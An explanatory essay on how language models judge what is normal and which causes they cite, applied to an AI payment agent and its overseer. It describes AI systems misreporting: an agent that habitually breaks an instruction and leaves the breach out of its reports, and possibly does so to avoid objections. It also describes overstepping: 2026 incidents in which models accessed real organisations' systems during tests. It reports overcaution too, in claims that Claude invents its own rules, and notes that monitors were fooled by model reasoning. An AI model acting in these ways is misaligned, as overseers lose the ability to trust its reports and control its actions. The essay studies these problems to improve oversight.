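The most basic source of a model's norms is the statistics of text. For any passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes identifying a model's norms from the whole range of continuations it would produce. On this proposal, "Should I get a cat?" and its Spanish translation differ in meaning for a model that answers yes more often in one language than in the other, even though a translator would treat them as equivalent. One also has to choose how to summarise the range. A few extreme continuations can move the mean far from the most probable one, although several such summaries were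 correlated in the paper's experiment.

These probabilities describe what people write, which differs from what happens. Hardly anyone writes that a room contained oxygen, and plane crashes get more coverage than safe landings. Text is also full of explanations of fires that cite lightning and leave out oxygen. A model could learn to do the same by imitating them, without comparing how common lightning and oxygen are.

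Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written code of conduct. This training teaches the model prescriptive norms and may also change what it treats as usual. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) makes that claim in its title.

Instructions are a third source of norms. A company that deploys an agent can give it house rules, and a user can add more. These rules may be new to the model, so they can create a norm on the spot.

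An agent's past work in deployment could also affect its sense of what is normal. A model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, so that work has an effect only if the system gives the agent logs, notes or summaries of it. What counts as the agent's usual practice then depends on what those records include.

These sources can conflict. Suppose a shop's refund agent is instructed to get a manager's approval before paying anything above £100, but its log shows 60 refunds of about £150 that it paid first and a manager approved afterwards. Paying the next one before approval would be normal for the agent but would violate its instructions. Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story involves the same conflict, and there the rule counted for more than the frequency. Nobody seems to have tested how a model weighs its instructions against its own record.

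### Answers that drift towards an ideal

Bear and Knobe found that the amount people call normal lies between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 shows the same pattern. They asked it about 40 quantities, such as hours of television a day, using separate conversations to ask for the average amount, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

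To measure drift, they calculated

α = (average − first number) × sign(average − ideal),

which is positive when the first number lies on the ideal's side of the average. For the 36 quantities with consistent answers, α was positive in 24, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.033). The researchers concluded that the model's answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal.

The individual answers make this conclusion doubtful. The table compares some of them with people's answers to the same questions in an earlier study by Bear and others.

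| Quantity | GPT-4: average / ideal / first number | People: average / ideal / first number |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV a day | 3.4 / 1.9 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 1.6 / 2.9 |
| Calories a day | 2,400 / 2,000 / 3.7 | 2,226 / 1,900 / 1,859 |
| Minutes late for an appointment | 14.4 / 0 / 3.1 | 14.2 / 3.0 / 13.6 |
| % of high-school students drinking underage | 32.6 / 0 / 5.2 | 35.8 / 13.7 / 33.0 |
| Minutes on social media a day | 144 / 30 / 3.1 | 61 / 35 / 59 |

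GPT-4's first number fell between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 quantities, even where that was implausible, as with 3.7 calories a day. It seems to have treated each question as a request for any small number. Most of the quantities, such as lies and sugary drinks, have an ideal below their average, so a small number usually falls on the ideal's side of the average. A program that always answered 3 would have landed on that side for 26 of the 36 quantities, more than GPT-4 did.

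GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 quantities, including underage drinking and how many times a person loses their temper in a week. People's average ideal was zero for only one, cheating on a partner. GPT-4's strict ideals fit the idea that later training teaches models how things should be, but the experiment did not compare GPT-4 with a version without this training.

Sivaprasad and colleagues' second experiment avoids the problem of the small numbers. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. Each figure came with a grade. In one version, more glubbing was healthier and earned better grades, and in another, the reverse was true. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both. But when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers averaging 46.7 when more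 was better and 36.5 when less was better. Random grades or no grades produced no significant shift. A few lines of instructions were therefore enough to create an ideal that changed the answer. However, the downward shift was much larger than the upward one, and the wording described doctors' advice, which may have made the question sound like a request for a recommendation.

In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of things such as dogs, grandmothers and high-school teachers. Its ratings of how prototypical each example was differed from its ratings of how average it was, and the difference was toward the ideal in 39 of 46 cases. The model's drift correlated at 0.33 with the drift in people's ratings. For the 36 quantities the correlation was −0.02, but the small numbers make that figure hard to interpret.

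In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues extended their earlier work in a larger study. According to their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), they tested 15 models on 500 concepts and found the drift throughout. The drift grew with model size and with training to follow instructions, and the models' ideals often clashed with people's. In a case study, GPT-4 played a doctor and recommended shorter recovery times than the average it had stated. There does not seem to be an independent replication yet.

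A model's samples may also be a poor guide to what it considers normal because of how it was trained. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions leaves them able to state roughly how a quantity varies, but causes their answers not to vary that way when they are asked for one case at a time. A drift in single answers could therefore come from faulty sampling as well as from a blend of average and ideal. Asking a model to describe the whole distribution is probably a better way to find out what it considers usual. Single answers still matter for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent acts on the option it generates.

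### Rules, customs and disapproval

To treat an act as a violation, a model has to decide whether the act broke the rule, which is not always obvious. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared how models and people decide whether a rule was broken when its wording and purpose conflict. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a trained guide dog violates the wording but not the purpose, and a customer who brings a badly behaved monkey does the reverse.

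In their first experiment, 115 people and four models (Llama 3.2 90b, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) rated whether the characters broke the rule. Because the models may have seen published stories in training, the researchers also wrote matching new ones after the models' training data ended. Both the wording and the purpose affected people's and every model's ratings. With the new stories, people relied slightly less on the wording, which nobody had predicted, and all four models also relied less on it. This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating published answers.

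The models did not fully match people. The shift was tiny in people and much larger in the models, and the models differed significantly from each other. The researchers also discarded more than a quarter of GPT-4o's answers, mostly because it failed an attention check. The models' answers varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as they could. The typical standard deviation was 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, against 1.16 for people. The later experiments brought the total to 13 models, and the effects of wording and purpose remained when the researchers changed the instructions and the rating scale.

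Customs are harder to test than written rules because they depend on the place and the occasion. Laughing, for example, is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5, later repeated with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If models underestimate how much customs vary, they will probably be least reliable about what is normal for people whose customs are unusual in the models' training text.

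Models can also recognise a breach but misjudge how much it matters. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models anyone can download overestimated how wrong norm violations were, while the closed commercial models, apart from Claude, gave ratings close to people's. Asked how others would react to a violation, all the models tended to predict more punishment and intervention than people did. On the normality view, a model that takes minor breaches too seriously should also be too ready to cite them as causes, but these experiments did not test causal judgments.

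### MoCa and the weight of each factor

The largest direct comparison of people's and models' judgments of actual causes is *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses 144 causal stories transcribed from 20 cognitive science papers, including the pen story. In another story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break.

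For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. The researchers labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. This gave 48 yes, 50 no and 46 ambiguous stories. They checked how often each model's answer fell into the same class. GPT-4 did best, at 43.1%, and Anthropic's first Claude model scored 36.1%. A program that answered "no" every time would have scored about 35%, and most of the models did little better.

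A single score does not show why a model disagrees with people. Two experts therefore recorded whether each story's structure was conjunctive or disjunctive, whether the event was normal, whether the norm at issue was statistical or prescriptive, whether the agent was aware of what they were doing, whether the candidate cause was an action or an omission, and when it happened. The researchers then compared the average probability of a "yes" answer between stories with and without each feature. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say yes when the event was abnormal.

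Models differed most clearly from people, and from each other, on normality and the type of norm:

- **Normality.** The smaller models did not favour abnormal events over normal ones. One of OpenAI's larger models, text-davinci-003, favoured them more strongly than people did.
- **Type of norm.** People tended to say yes when the event violated a prescriptive norm. GPT-4 and Claude showed a similar tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned strongly towards violations of statistical norms.

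Since OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in a similar way, the researchers suggest that training methods can change such tendencies.

Other results suggest that a model can know a norm without using it as people do. When Nie and colleagues gave an earlier model, text-davinci-002, a few examples and asked which factors a causal story contained, it was right 85.5% of the time, yet its causal judgments matched people's in only 37.8% of stories. They also read GPT-4's explanations for ten of its mismatches on causal stories and found no factual misstatements, whereas the smallest model they checked misstated the facts in eight of ten. The larger models' disagreements with people therefore seem to come mostly from how they weighed the facts, although ten explanations is a small sample.

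The analysis of factors averages over all the stories with abnormal events, which mixes abnormal inflation in conjunctive cases with abnormal deflation in disjunctive ones. A model that always favoured the abnormal event could therefore look quite similar to people on that measure, or seem to exaggerate the human tendency. The stories also came from different experiments, so those with abnormal events may differ in other ways from those with normal ones.

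### HCR-Bench and answers carried over

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a larger test, HCR-Bench, with 1,093 items. Each item has a story, a question such as "Did X cause Y?", a yes or no answer, and notes on which events were necessary, sufficient, norm-violating or intended. One item resembles the story of the unoiled machine. Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate notices and does nothing, though oiling it is not her job. The recorded answer is that Kate's omission did cause the breakdown. In Knobe's study, people largely denied that Jane, Kate's counterpart, was a cause, so Kate's noticing seems to matter a lot.

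Zhang and colleagues compared plain prompting with a procedure called HCR-Reasoner. It asks a model to identify the events and judge each factor, and then applies fixed rules to reach an answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Plain prompt | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 68.1 |
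| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 | 64.8 |

Since 53.8% of the answers are "yes", always saying yes would score 53.8. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, had the lowest scores with plain prompts.

The comparison with humans is harder to interpret. Four people answered 100 of the items and averaged 65.75%. With plain prompts, every model scored lower, by less than one point for Qwen2.5-72B and by more than ten for QwQ-32B. But the answer key records a yes or no whether participants split 51 to 49 or agreed unanimously, so someone who sides with the minority on close stories loses marks without having made a mistake.

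A bigger problem is where the answers came from. Only 133 items come directly from stories with human data. Zhang and colleagues made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story and supplying a new answer. For the remaining 930, GPT-4o rewrote the earlier items in new settings, and each rewrite kept its original's answer. The researchers checked 310 of the rewrites by hand and found a flaw in only two, but they did not collect new judgments from participants. A rewrite can keep the original's structure and broken rule but make the breach seem more or less serious, which might change people's answers.

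The rewritten items also give HCR-Reasoner an advantage. The researchers checked that the procedure's own rules produced the recorded answer from each item's recorded factors, and every item passed. The rules therefore match the recorded answer on all 930 items whenever the model judges the factors correctly. The gains in the table show that models can follow the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it captures how people select causes. When either cause is enough, the rules compare how responsible each agent is, based partly on who violated a norm. If the rule-breaker comes out as more responsible, the rules will cite that person, whereas people give the rule-breaker a lower rating.

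### Inferring a cause and selecting one

Two more recent studies do not test causal selection, though they may look as if they do. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which either of two causes can produce an effect, an arrangement statisticians call a collider. The models and students estimated probabilities, such as how likely one cause is to be present given that the effect occurred and the other cause is present.

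When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one was present should make the other less probable, because the first is enough to explain the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and always produces the effect, and nothing else can produce it. If the effect occurs, the probability that the first cause was present is 1 when the second is absent and 0.5 when the second is present, a difference of 0.5. People typically adjust far too little, and the students' difference was about 0.1. Most of the models adjusted more than the students did.

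The models also tended to assume that the stated causes were the only ones, while people allowed for unmentioned causes. The researchers conclude that models could compensate for people's biases but may do worse when the situation is uncertain.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of patients in which a treatment made no difference to recovery. On a scale up to 100, GPT-4o-Mini rated the treatment's effectiveness at 76 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 33. The study had no human comparison group, and the researchers note that models may avoid the ends of a scale. Still, the result suggests that an AI agent may misjudge what is normal when it learns from its own logs, which are much like these lists.

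Neither study tests which of several known causes a model would cite. If Cheng is right that people select causes by working out which one was probably responsible, a model that infers causes differently from people might also select them differently, but nobody has tested this.

### What published stories cannot show about an agent's own work

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of causal selection in the newest models, though newer models have been tested on customs, disapproval and rules. The most recent models with results on HCR-Bench are from the start of 2025. GPT-4's 43% on MoCa is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would score, but it would also be rash to assume that newer models have closed the gap.

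Even if a current model matched people on every story in MoCa, it might not agree with its overseer about its own work. A vignette states the norm and usually has two candidate causes, whereas an agent's log may contain hundreds of events, and the norm that matters may be an expectation the overseer never wrote down. The model's answers could also match people's because its training data included the original papers, which are publicly available. Nunes and colleagues addressed this problem for judgments about rules by writing new stories. Zhang and colleagues' rewritten stories only partly address it for judgments about causes, since no new participants judged them.

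The average judgment of strangers is also a poor substitute for the judgment of one overseer. People were close to evenly split on 46 of MoCa's 144 stories, so a model can match the majority and still disagree with a particular person. In a vignette, the model judges other people's conduct, but when it explains its own work, its own action is usually among the candidate causes.

Models may also behave differently in practical use than in a test. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports an experiment on whether models avoid treating a correlation as a cause. Four models showed this caution in 91.7 to 100% of responses in an academic setting, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when the same statistics appeared in a request for practical advice. Asking the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships raised the rate to at least 71.4%, so they were evidently capable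 of caution even when they didn't show it at first.

A more direct test would use the agent's own task. Researchers could give an agent one job in which a bad result requires two of its actions, and another in which either action is enough. They could vary whether the instructions forbid one of the actions and how often the agent takes that action in the log. The agent and its overseer would then use the same record to say separately what was normal and what caused the result. If they agreed about what was normal but named different causes, the difference would come from how the agent selects causes, not from the norms it has learned.

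## Which reasons an AI agent reports when its normal differs from its overseer's

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a finance manager oversees the agent. One supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent pays the supplier's invoice to the account number it saved last year, without asking the supplier to confirm it. The company's bank normally stops a payment if the name on it differs from the name on the receiving account, but this check is down that afternoon. The old number now belongs to someone else, who receives the money.

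The loss required both the reused number and the name-check outage, so the causal structure is conjunctive. If the agent had asked, it would have learned the new number, and if the name check had been running, it would have stopped the payment. The agent and the manager agree on this but differ about what is normal. The agent reuses a saved number in 95% of its payments, and its log shows the name check down 5% of the time. The manager assumes that reuse is rare, at about 10% of payments, because the company's instructions require the agent to confirm every number. She also remembers a bad month at the bank and estimates that the check is down 30% of the time.

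Applied to each party's base rates, Icard and colleagues' necessity-sufficiency formula for conjunctive structures, 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)), gives these strengths:

| | Agent's base rate | Strength for the agent | Manager's base rate | Strength for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused the number | 0.95 | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.93 |
| Name check down | 0.05 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.00 | 0.30 | 1 − 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.73 |

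The agent therefore reports that the payment went astray because the bank's name check was down. The manager would have said it went astray because the agent did not confirm the number. Both statements are true, and both parties selected a cause the way people usually do.

The effect-size model, with every event sampled at its base rate, produces the same disagreement. It scores the outage 0.97 and reuse 0.05 with the agent's base rates, and reuse 0.53 and the outage 0.27 with the manager's. Both models rank the rarer cause first here, so the agent and the manager could assume very different base rates and still name the same cause, as long as they agreed about which factor was rarer.

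### What drops out of the report

The more often the agent takes the shortcut, the less likely its reports are to mention it, even though the danger grows. By the agent's own standard, reuse has a strength of 0.10 when the agent reuses 95% of numbers, but would have a strength of about 0.9 if it reused one in ten. In 1,000 payments, an unconfirmed number would coincide with an outage about 5 times at the lower rate of reuse and about 48 times at the higher one.

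The agent also stops reporting the shortcut once the shortcut is more common than whatever failed alongside it, even if it is not yet the agent's usual practice. Since the name check is down 5% of the time, the agent will stop citing reuse once it reuses more than 5% of numbers.

This holds only for conjunctive failures. If either factor were enough to misdirect money, the agent would rate reuse at 0.95 and the outage at 0.05, and would report the shortcut. But companies usually put several safeguards between a mistake and a loss, so losses tend to require several failures at once.

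The report can also leave the manager with a false belief. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg found that people who know an outcome needed two causes infer that the cited one was abnormal. When the manager reads that the name check was down, she will therefore assume that everything else was ordinary. To her, an ordinary payment has a confirmed number, so unless she looks at the log, she may conclude that the agent had confirmed this payment's number. She would have drawn the right conclusion if she had known the agent's norms.

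The manager's overestimate of how often outages happen could protect her. Harding and colleagues describe a woman who comes back from a work trip with a tan and explains it by saying she was in Rome. If her friend knows it rained in Rome all week, he will still wonder how she got the tan. In the same way, a manager who thinks the name check is down almost a third of the time may wonder why this payment in particular went wrong, and look further. A manager who knows outages are rare is more likely to accept the report without asking more.

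The two explanations suggest different repairs. The manager might act on the agent's report by complaining to the bank or holding payments while the check is down. Holding payments would prevent another loss of this kind, but the agent would still use unconfirmed numbers, including for payments to foreign banks that may not offer a name check. The company can also change the agent's behaviour directly, but it can only ask the bank to be more reliable.

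The two accounts also give the agent a different part. In the agent's report, the reuse is a background condition, like oxygen in a fire. In the manager's account, the agent broke an instruction and is responsible, which might lead her to give it less freedom. The agent may not have meant to hide its shortcut, but an agent that did could write exactly the same sentence, so the manager cannot tell from the report alone.

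### Norms that drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which an organisation gradually comes to accept what it once treated as a warning. Her example, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), was the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and the people involved came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

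Miller uses the same disaster to illustrate causal selection. People cite the faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere because most shuttles do not have faulty seals. On Vaughan's account, this is an outsider's view of what was normal. Damaged seals had become familiar inside the programme, so the exceptional cold on launch morning might have stood out more. An insider could have cited the cold and an outsider the seals, and both would have named a real cause, as the agent and the manager do.

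An agent that judges what is normal from its own log could drift in the same way. Each payment that arrives safely at an unconfirmed number adds a case where reuse was fine, although nobody has decided to relax the instruction. An agent that makes hundreds of payments a week could build up a long record of such cases before the first loss.

Drift can also make an agent stricter than its overseer. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, covers users' complaints that Anthropic's Claude models had sabotaged their work. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied any sabotage and attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, saying Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made up during long tasks. If that is right, an agent may cite a breach of a rule its overseer has never heard of, or not mention the rule because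 it seems too obvious. But Arbus was defending his company's product, and the article reports no independent check of his explanation.

### Which causes people cited for the 2026 incidents

People, not agents, wrote the public accounts of AI incidents in 2026, but these accounts show a similar split. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. The harm required both the open connection and a model that acted against the systems it reached.

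Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to a misconfigured test, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and according to the post, the models therefore mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. The post also criticised the models' conduct, for example because one of them continued after recognising that its target was real.

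A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited both a failure of operational security and two failures of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's longer assessment in September, which also covered a fourth incident, concentrated on the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", but still maintained that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet.

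Both factors seem to be but-for causes. Isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents, and some evidence suggests that a different model would have behaved differently. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations predict behaviour in real settings.

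The change between July and September came partly from what Anthropic had learned, not only from selecting different causes. In July, it had largely accepted what the models wrote about their beliefs. It then re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong.

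The press coverage of the September assessment shows selection more clearly because the outlets were describing the same document. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the incidents "a problem in the evaluation supply chain" and noted that one outside company had built all four tests. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* mentioned the misconfiguration, but said in a subheading that Anthropic blamed the models' reasoning and recklessness.

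The outlets may have been making different comparisons. Someone who compares the four incidents will notice that they share a test builder. Someone who compares the models will notice that all of them had an open connection but only some stopped when they recognised a real target, so they differ in their conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, treats reports of misaligned models at Anthropic and OpenAI as signs of deeper problems in how the companies approach safety.

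The proposed fixes tended to match the cited cause. After the July post, SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* quoted security specialists who recommended isolation, restricted access and kill switches, including Diana Kelley, who advised, "don't rely on intent, rely on controls." The article also made the company's claim more definite. Anthropic had said that the line between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp and that these failures were closer to one kind, but the article reported that it had blamed infrastructure "rather than" model alignment. The September assessment, which cited the models' conduct, described new pre-release tests for that conduct and more training against it.

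The assessment also contains evidence about the agents' own accounts. SC Media reports that when Anthropic questioned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 after the fourth incident, the model said in 79% of its answers that the system it had entered was a target built for the exercise, and in 21% that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. It never suggested that the system probably belonged to an unrelated organisation, which was what an overseer most needed to know.

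An overseer who relies on an agent's stated reasons can come to share the agent's view of the situation. Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when the company showed them the same tool outputs without the preceding context. The model's assumptions seem to have depended partly on the task it was already doing.

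An agent may leave a factor out because of who will read the report, as well as because its norms differ from its overseer's. Mythos 5, for example, was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Miller's proposal and the experiments since

Miller proposed that AI systems should use abnormality both to decide when to explain and to choose which causes to give. People mostly ask for explanations of things that surprise them, so an agent that explains every decision unprompted will become distracting as its users get to know it. An agent that can identify the abnormal events in a causal chain could also give better explanations. Miller expected identifying these events to be straightforward for systems that work with probabilities or explicit norms, and difficult for others.

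He also suggested using the normal case as the default comparison. If a patient asks why a program diagnosed glaucoma, the program can explain how the patient differs from typical people without the disease. That comparison uses the general population as its standard, but his survey suggests that people also adapt their explanations to the listener. In one study he describes, participants read a police report about an assault in a school fight and then explained the assault to another person. They tended to cite abnormal factors they thought the listener didn't know about, and changed their explanation when the listener's knowledge was different.

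When Miller wrote, he knew of no study that had used people's cognitive biases to select an AI system's explanation from a set of causes. Later experiments have come close to his proposal. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists abnormality, relevance and how easily someone could change a factor as three goals that an AI system could use to select its reasons, but its experiments tested only relevance. Participants judged whether movie reviews were positive, with help from a program that highlighted the words behind its verdict. Some versions greyed out the words that the participant, or a panel of similar people, would probably consider irrelevant.

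Across two experiments with 118 and 161 participants, Lai and colleagues found evidence that selecting reasons by relevance improved decisions and made people less likely to follow the program when it was wrong. The result does not carry over directly to selecting by abnormality, which, they note, can favour reasons that do not match the listener's own thinking, while selecting by relevance favours those that do.

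Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested something closer to the payment case in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). Participants chose exercises for people with the help of an AI system. In one condition, the system predicted what an average person would choose and explained only how its own recommendation differed. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved participants' own skill at the task significantly more than explanations that justified the recommendation, without reducing the accuracy of their decisions.

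The experiment gives limited support for selecting reasons by what the listener expects. Explanations that used a predicted choice produced more learning than those that used a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. The study measured only short-term learning, and it varied which recommendation the listener would expect rather than how normal each cause seemed to them.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) concerns the other half of Miller's proposal, when to explain. Volunteers read about a household robot that did something unexpected in a kitchen, then rated their surprise and said whether they wanted an explanation, so that the researchers could test whether surprise predicted wanting one. The volunteers also rated six kinds of explanation, which differed in whether they mentioned goals, beliefs, intentions or context, but not in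 how abnormal the cited cause was.

No published experiment seems to have compared an AI agent's explanations selected by abnormality with explanations selected another way. There also seems to be none that gave an agent and its overseer different norms and measured what the overseer then believed or repaired.

### Four ways to write the report

The payment agent could change its report in at least four ways.

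| Remedy | What the agent would write |
|---|---|
| Select by the manager's norms | I did not confirm the account number. |
| Cite whatever is abnormal on either standard | I did not confirm the account number, and the bank's name check was down. |
| State base rates | The name check was down, as it is 5% of the time. I had reused a saved number, as I do in 95% of payments. |
| Name the rule broken | The name check was down. I had also broken the instruction to confirm every number. |

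The agent could select reasons by the manager's norms, as the speakers in the George study did. It would need to learn what surprises her, and might do so by adapting Lai and colleagues' method. Their participants marked the important words in ten reviews, and a simple program used about 100 such labels per person to predict which words that person would consider relevant in new reviews. The manager could likewise mark the steps she had not expected in ten past payments.

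This takes work, and Lai and colleagues found that giving input raised people's overall workload. The agent would also inherit the manager's mistakes. Since she overestimates how often the name check fails, she would seldom hear about outages. An agent that can predict what its overseer will object to could also avoid objections by leaving those things out. Lai and colleagues greyed out words instead of hiding them, which kept the full set of reasons visible. An agent could similarly attach a complete list of reasons to its short report.

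The agent could cite whatever is abnormal by either its own standard or its overseer's. In the payment case, this gives the manager both causes in a few extra words. Miller describes a study of song recommendations in which people least liked explanations that were accurate but incomplete. The same researchers advised designers to be complete without overwhelming people, which is harder with a real log because it may contain dozens of events that one party or the other finds unusual. The agent would also mention its shortcut in every report, and the manager might stop noticing it. The reports would still omit any factor that both consider normal, such as the company's practice of keeping saved numbers for years without an expiry date.

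Stating base rates exposes the mismatch directly, because the manager learns that the agent almost never confirms a number. Miller warns that statistics alone make poor explanations. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. In the agent's report, however, the figures accompany the causes. The agent also has to choose which payments to count. An agent that reuses numbers in 95% of all payments may do so in only half of payments to suppliers with a new address, and the second figure would be more informative here.

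**Naming the rule broken** is the best protection against drift, because repeating a breach doesn't make it any less a breach. It works only if somebody wrote the rule down and the agent recognises the breach, and models don't always recognise breaches as people would. Anthropic now asks the outside organisations that test its models to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A model that finds an open connection and uses it has then broken an instruction, whereas under the other wording it has only discovered that a statement was false. The drawback is that outdated rules will fill the reports with breaches that nobody minds.

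Combining the last two remedies is probably best. The agent could report, "I broke the instruction to confirm every number, as I do in 95% of payments." This one short sentence gives the manager the cause, the rule and the habit, and the agent doesn't have to guess what she considers normal.

### When the agent's figures are better

The manager's norms, used as the standard so far, might be wrong. The agent counted outages, while she relied on memory, so its 5% is probably more accurate than her 30%. If she corrected only that figure, the outage's strength for her would be 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.955 and the strength of reuse would be 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.905, so she would cite the outage, as the agent did. Her original choice therefore depended on a probable mistake about the bank as well as on her rule for the agent.

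Reuse would still be a much stronger cause for her than for the agent, so she would want to know about both. The agent's 95% is accurate as a frequency, but whether the agent should reuse numbers depends on the company's instructions, not on the log.

The log might still be a reason to change the instructions. Suppose that one saved number in 1,000 is out of date, independently of everything else. A payment then goes astray only if the agent reuses the number, the name check is down and the number is out of date, which happens about 5 times in 100,000 payments. Confirming every number would prevent those losses but would require about 95,000 extra messages to suppliers. For small invoices, the manager might reasonably decide that the agent's habit is better than her rule.

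An agent that reported only what its overseer already considered abnormal would never give her the information to make that decision. Buçinca and colleagues' result suggests that she could also learn from explanations that address what she wrongly expects. This strengthens the case for stating frequencies, but the agent's log is incomplete. For example, it records that a payment left the account but may not record that a supplier never received it.

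### Measuring the match on real decisions

A company could measure how well an agent's reports match its overseer's judgment by using decisions that the agent has already made:

1. **Draw a sample.** It should include every payment that went wrong and a random selection of those that went well, because habits drift while nothing is going wrong.
2. **List the factors.** Someone other than the agent should work out from the raw log what each outcome depended on. If the agent made the list, whatever it treats as background might already be missing.
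3. **Ask both parties separately.** The manager and the agent each estimate how often every factor occurs, mark any that broke a rule and choose which to report. For a payment that arrived safely, they say what they would have cited if it had gone astray.
4. **Compare the answers with each other and with the log.**

The most useful figure is the omission rate, which is how often the agent leaves out a factor that the manager would have cited. If the agent did this in 40 of 200 randomly chosen payments, the rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The company should also check how often the two agree about which factor was rarer, since that judgment determines which cause each of them names in conjunctive cases. Comparing both sets of frequency estimates with the log would show whose are more accurate.

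To find the source of the omissions, the company could give the agent the manager's base rates and rules and ask it to choose again which causes to report. If its choices still differ from hers, the mismatch in norms does not fully explain the omissions. The company could also compare the agent's answers during a long task with those of a fresh copy that sees only the log. A large gap would suggest that the agent's norms had shifted during the task.

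According to RBC-Ukraine, the software founder Drew Breunig argues that questioning a model about its actions proves nothing, because after a failed session it almost always apologises, even if its decision was right. This is a good reason to ask about successful payments in the same neutral words as failed ones, and to rely on the log for what the agent did.

A second manager should judge the same payments. If the two managers name the same cause in only 80% of cases, an agent that agrees with one of them 80% of the time is doing as well as a colleague would.
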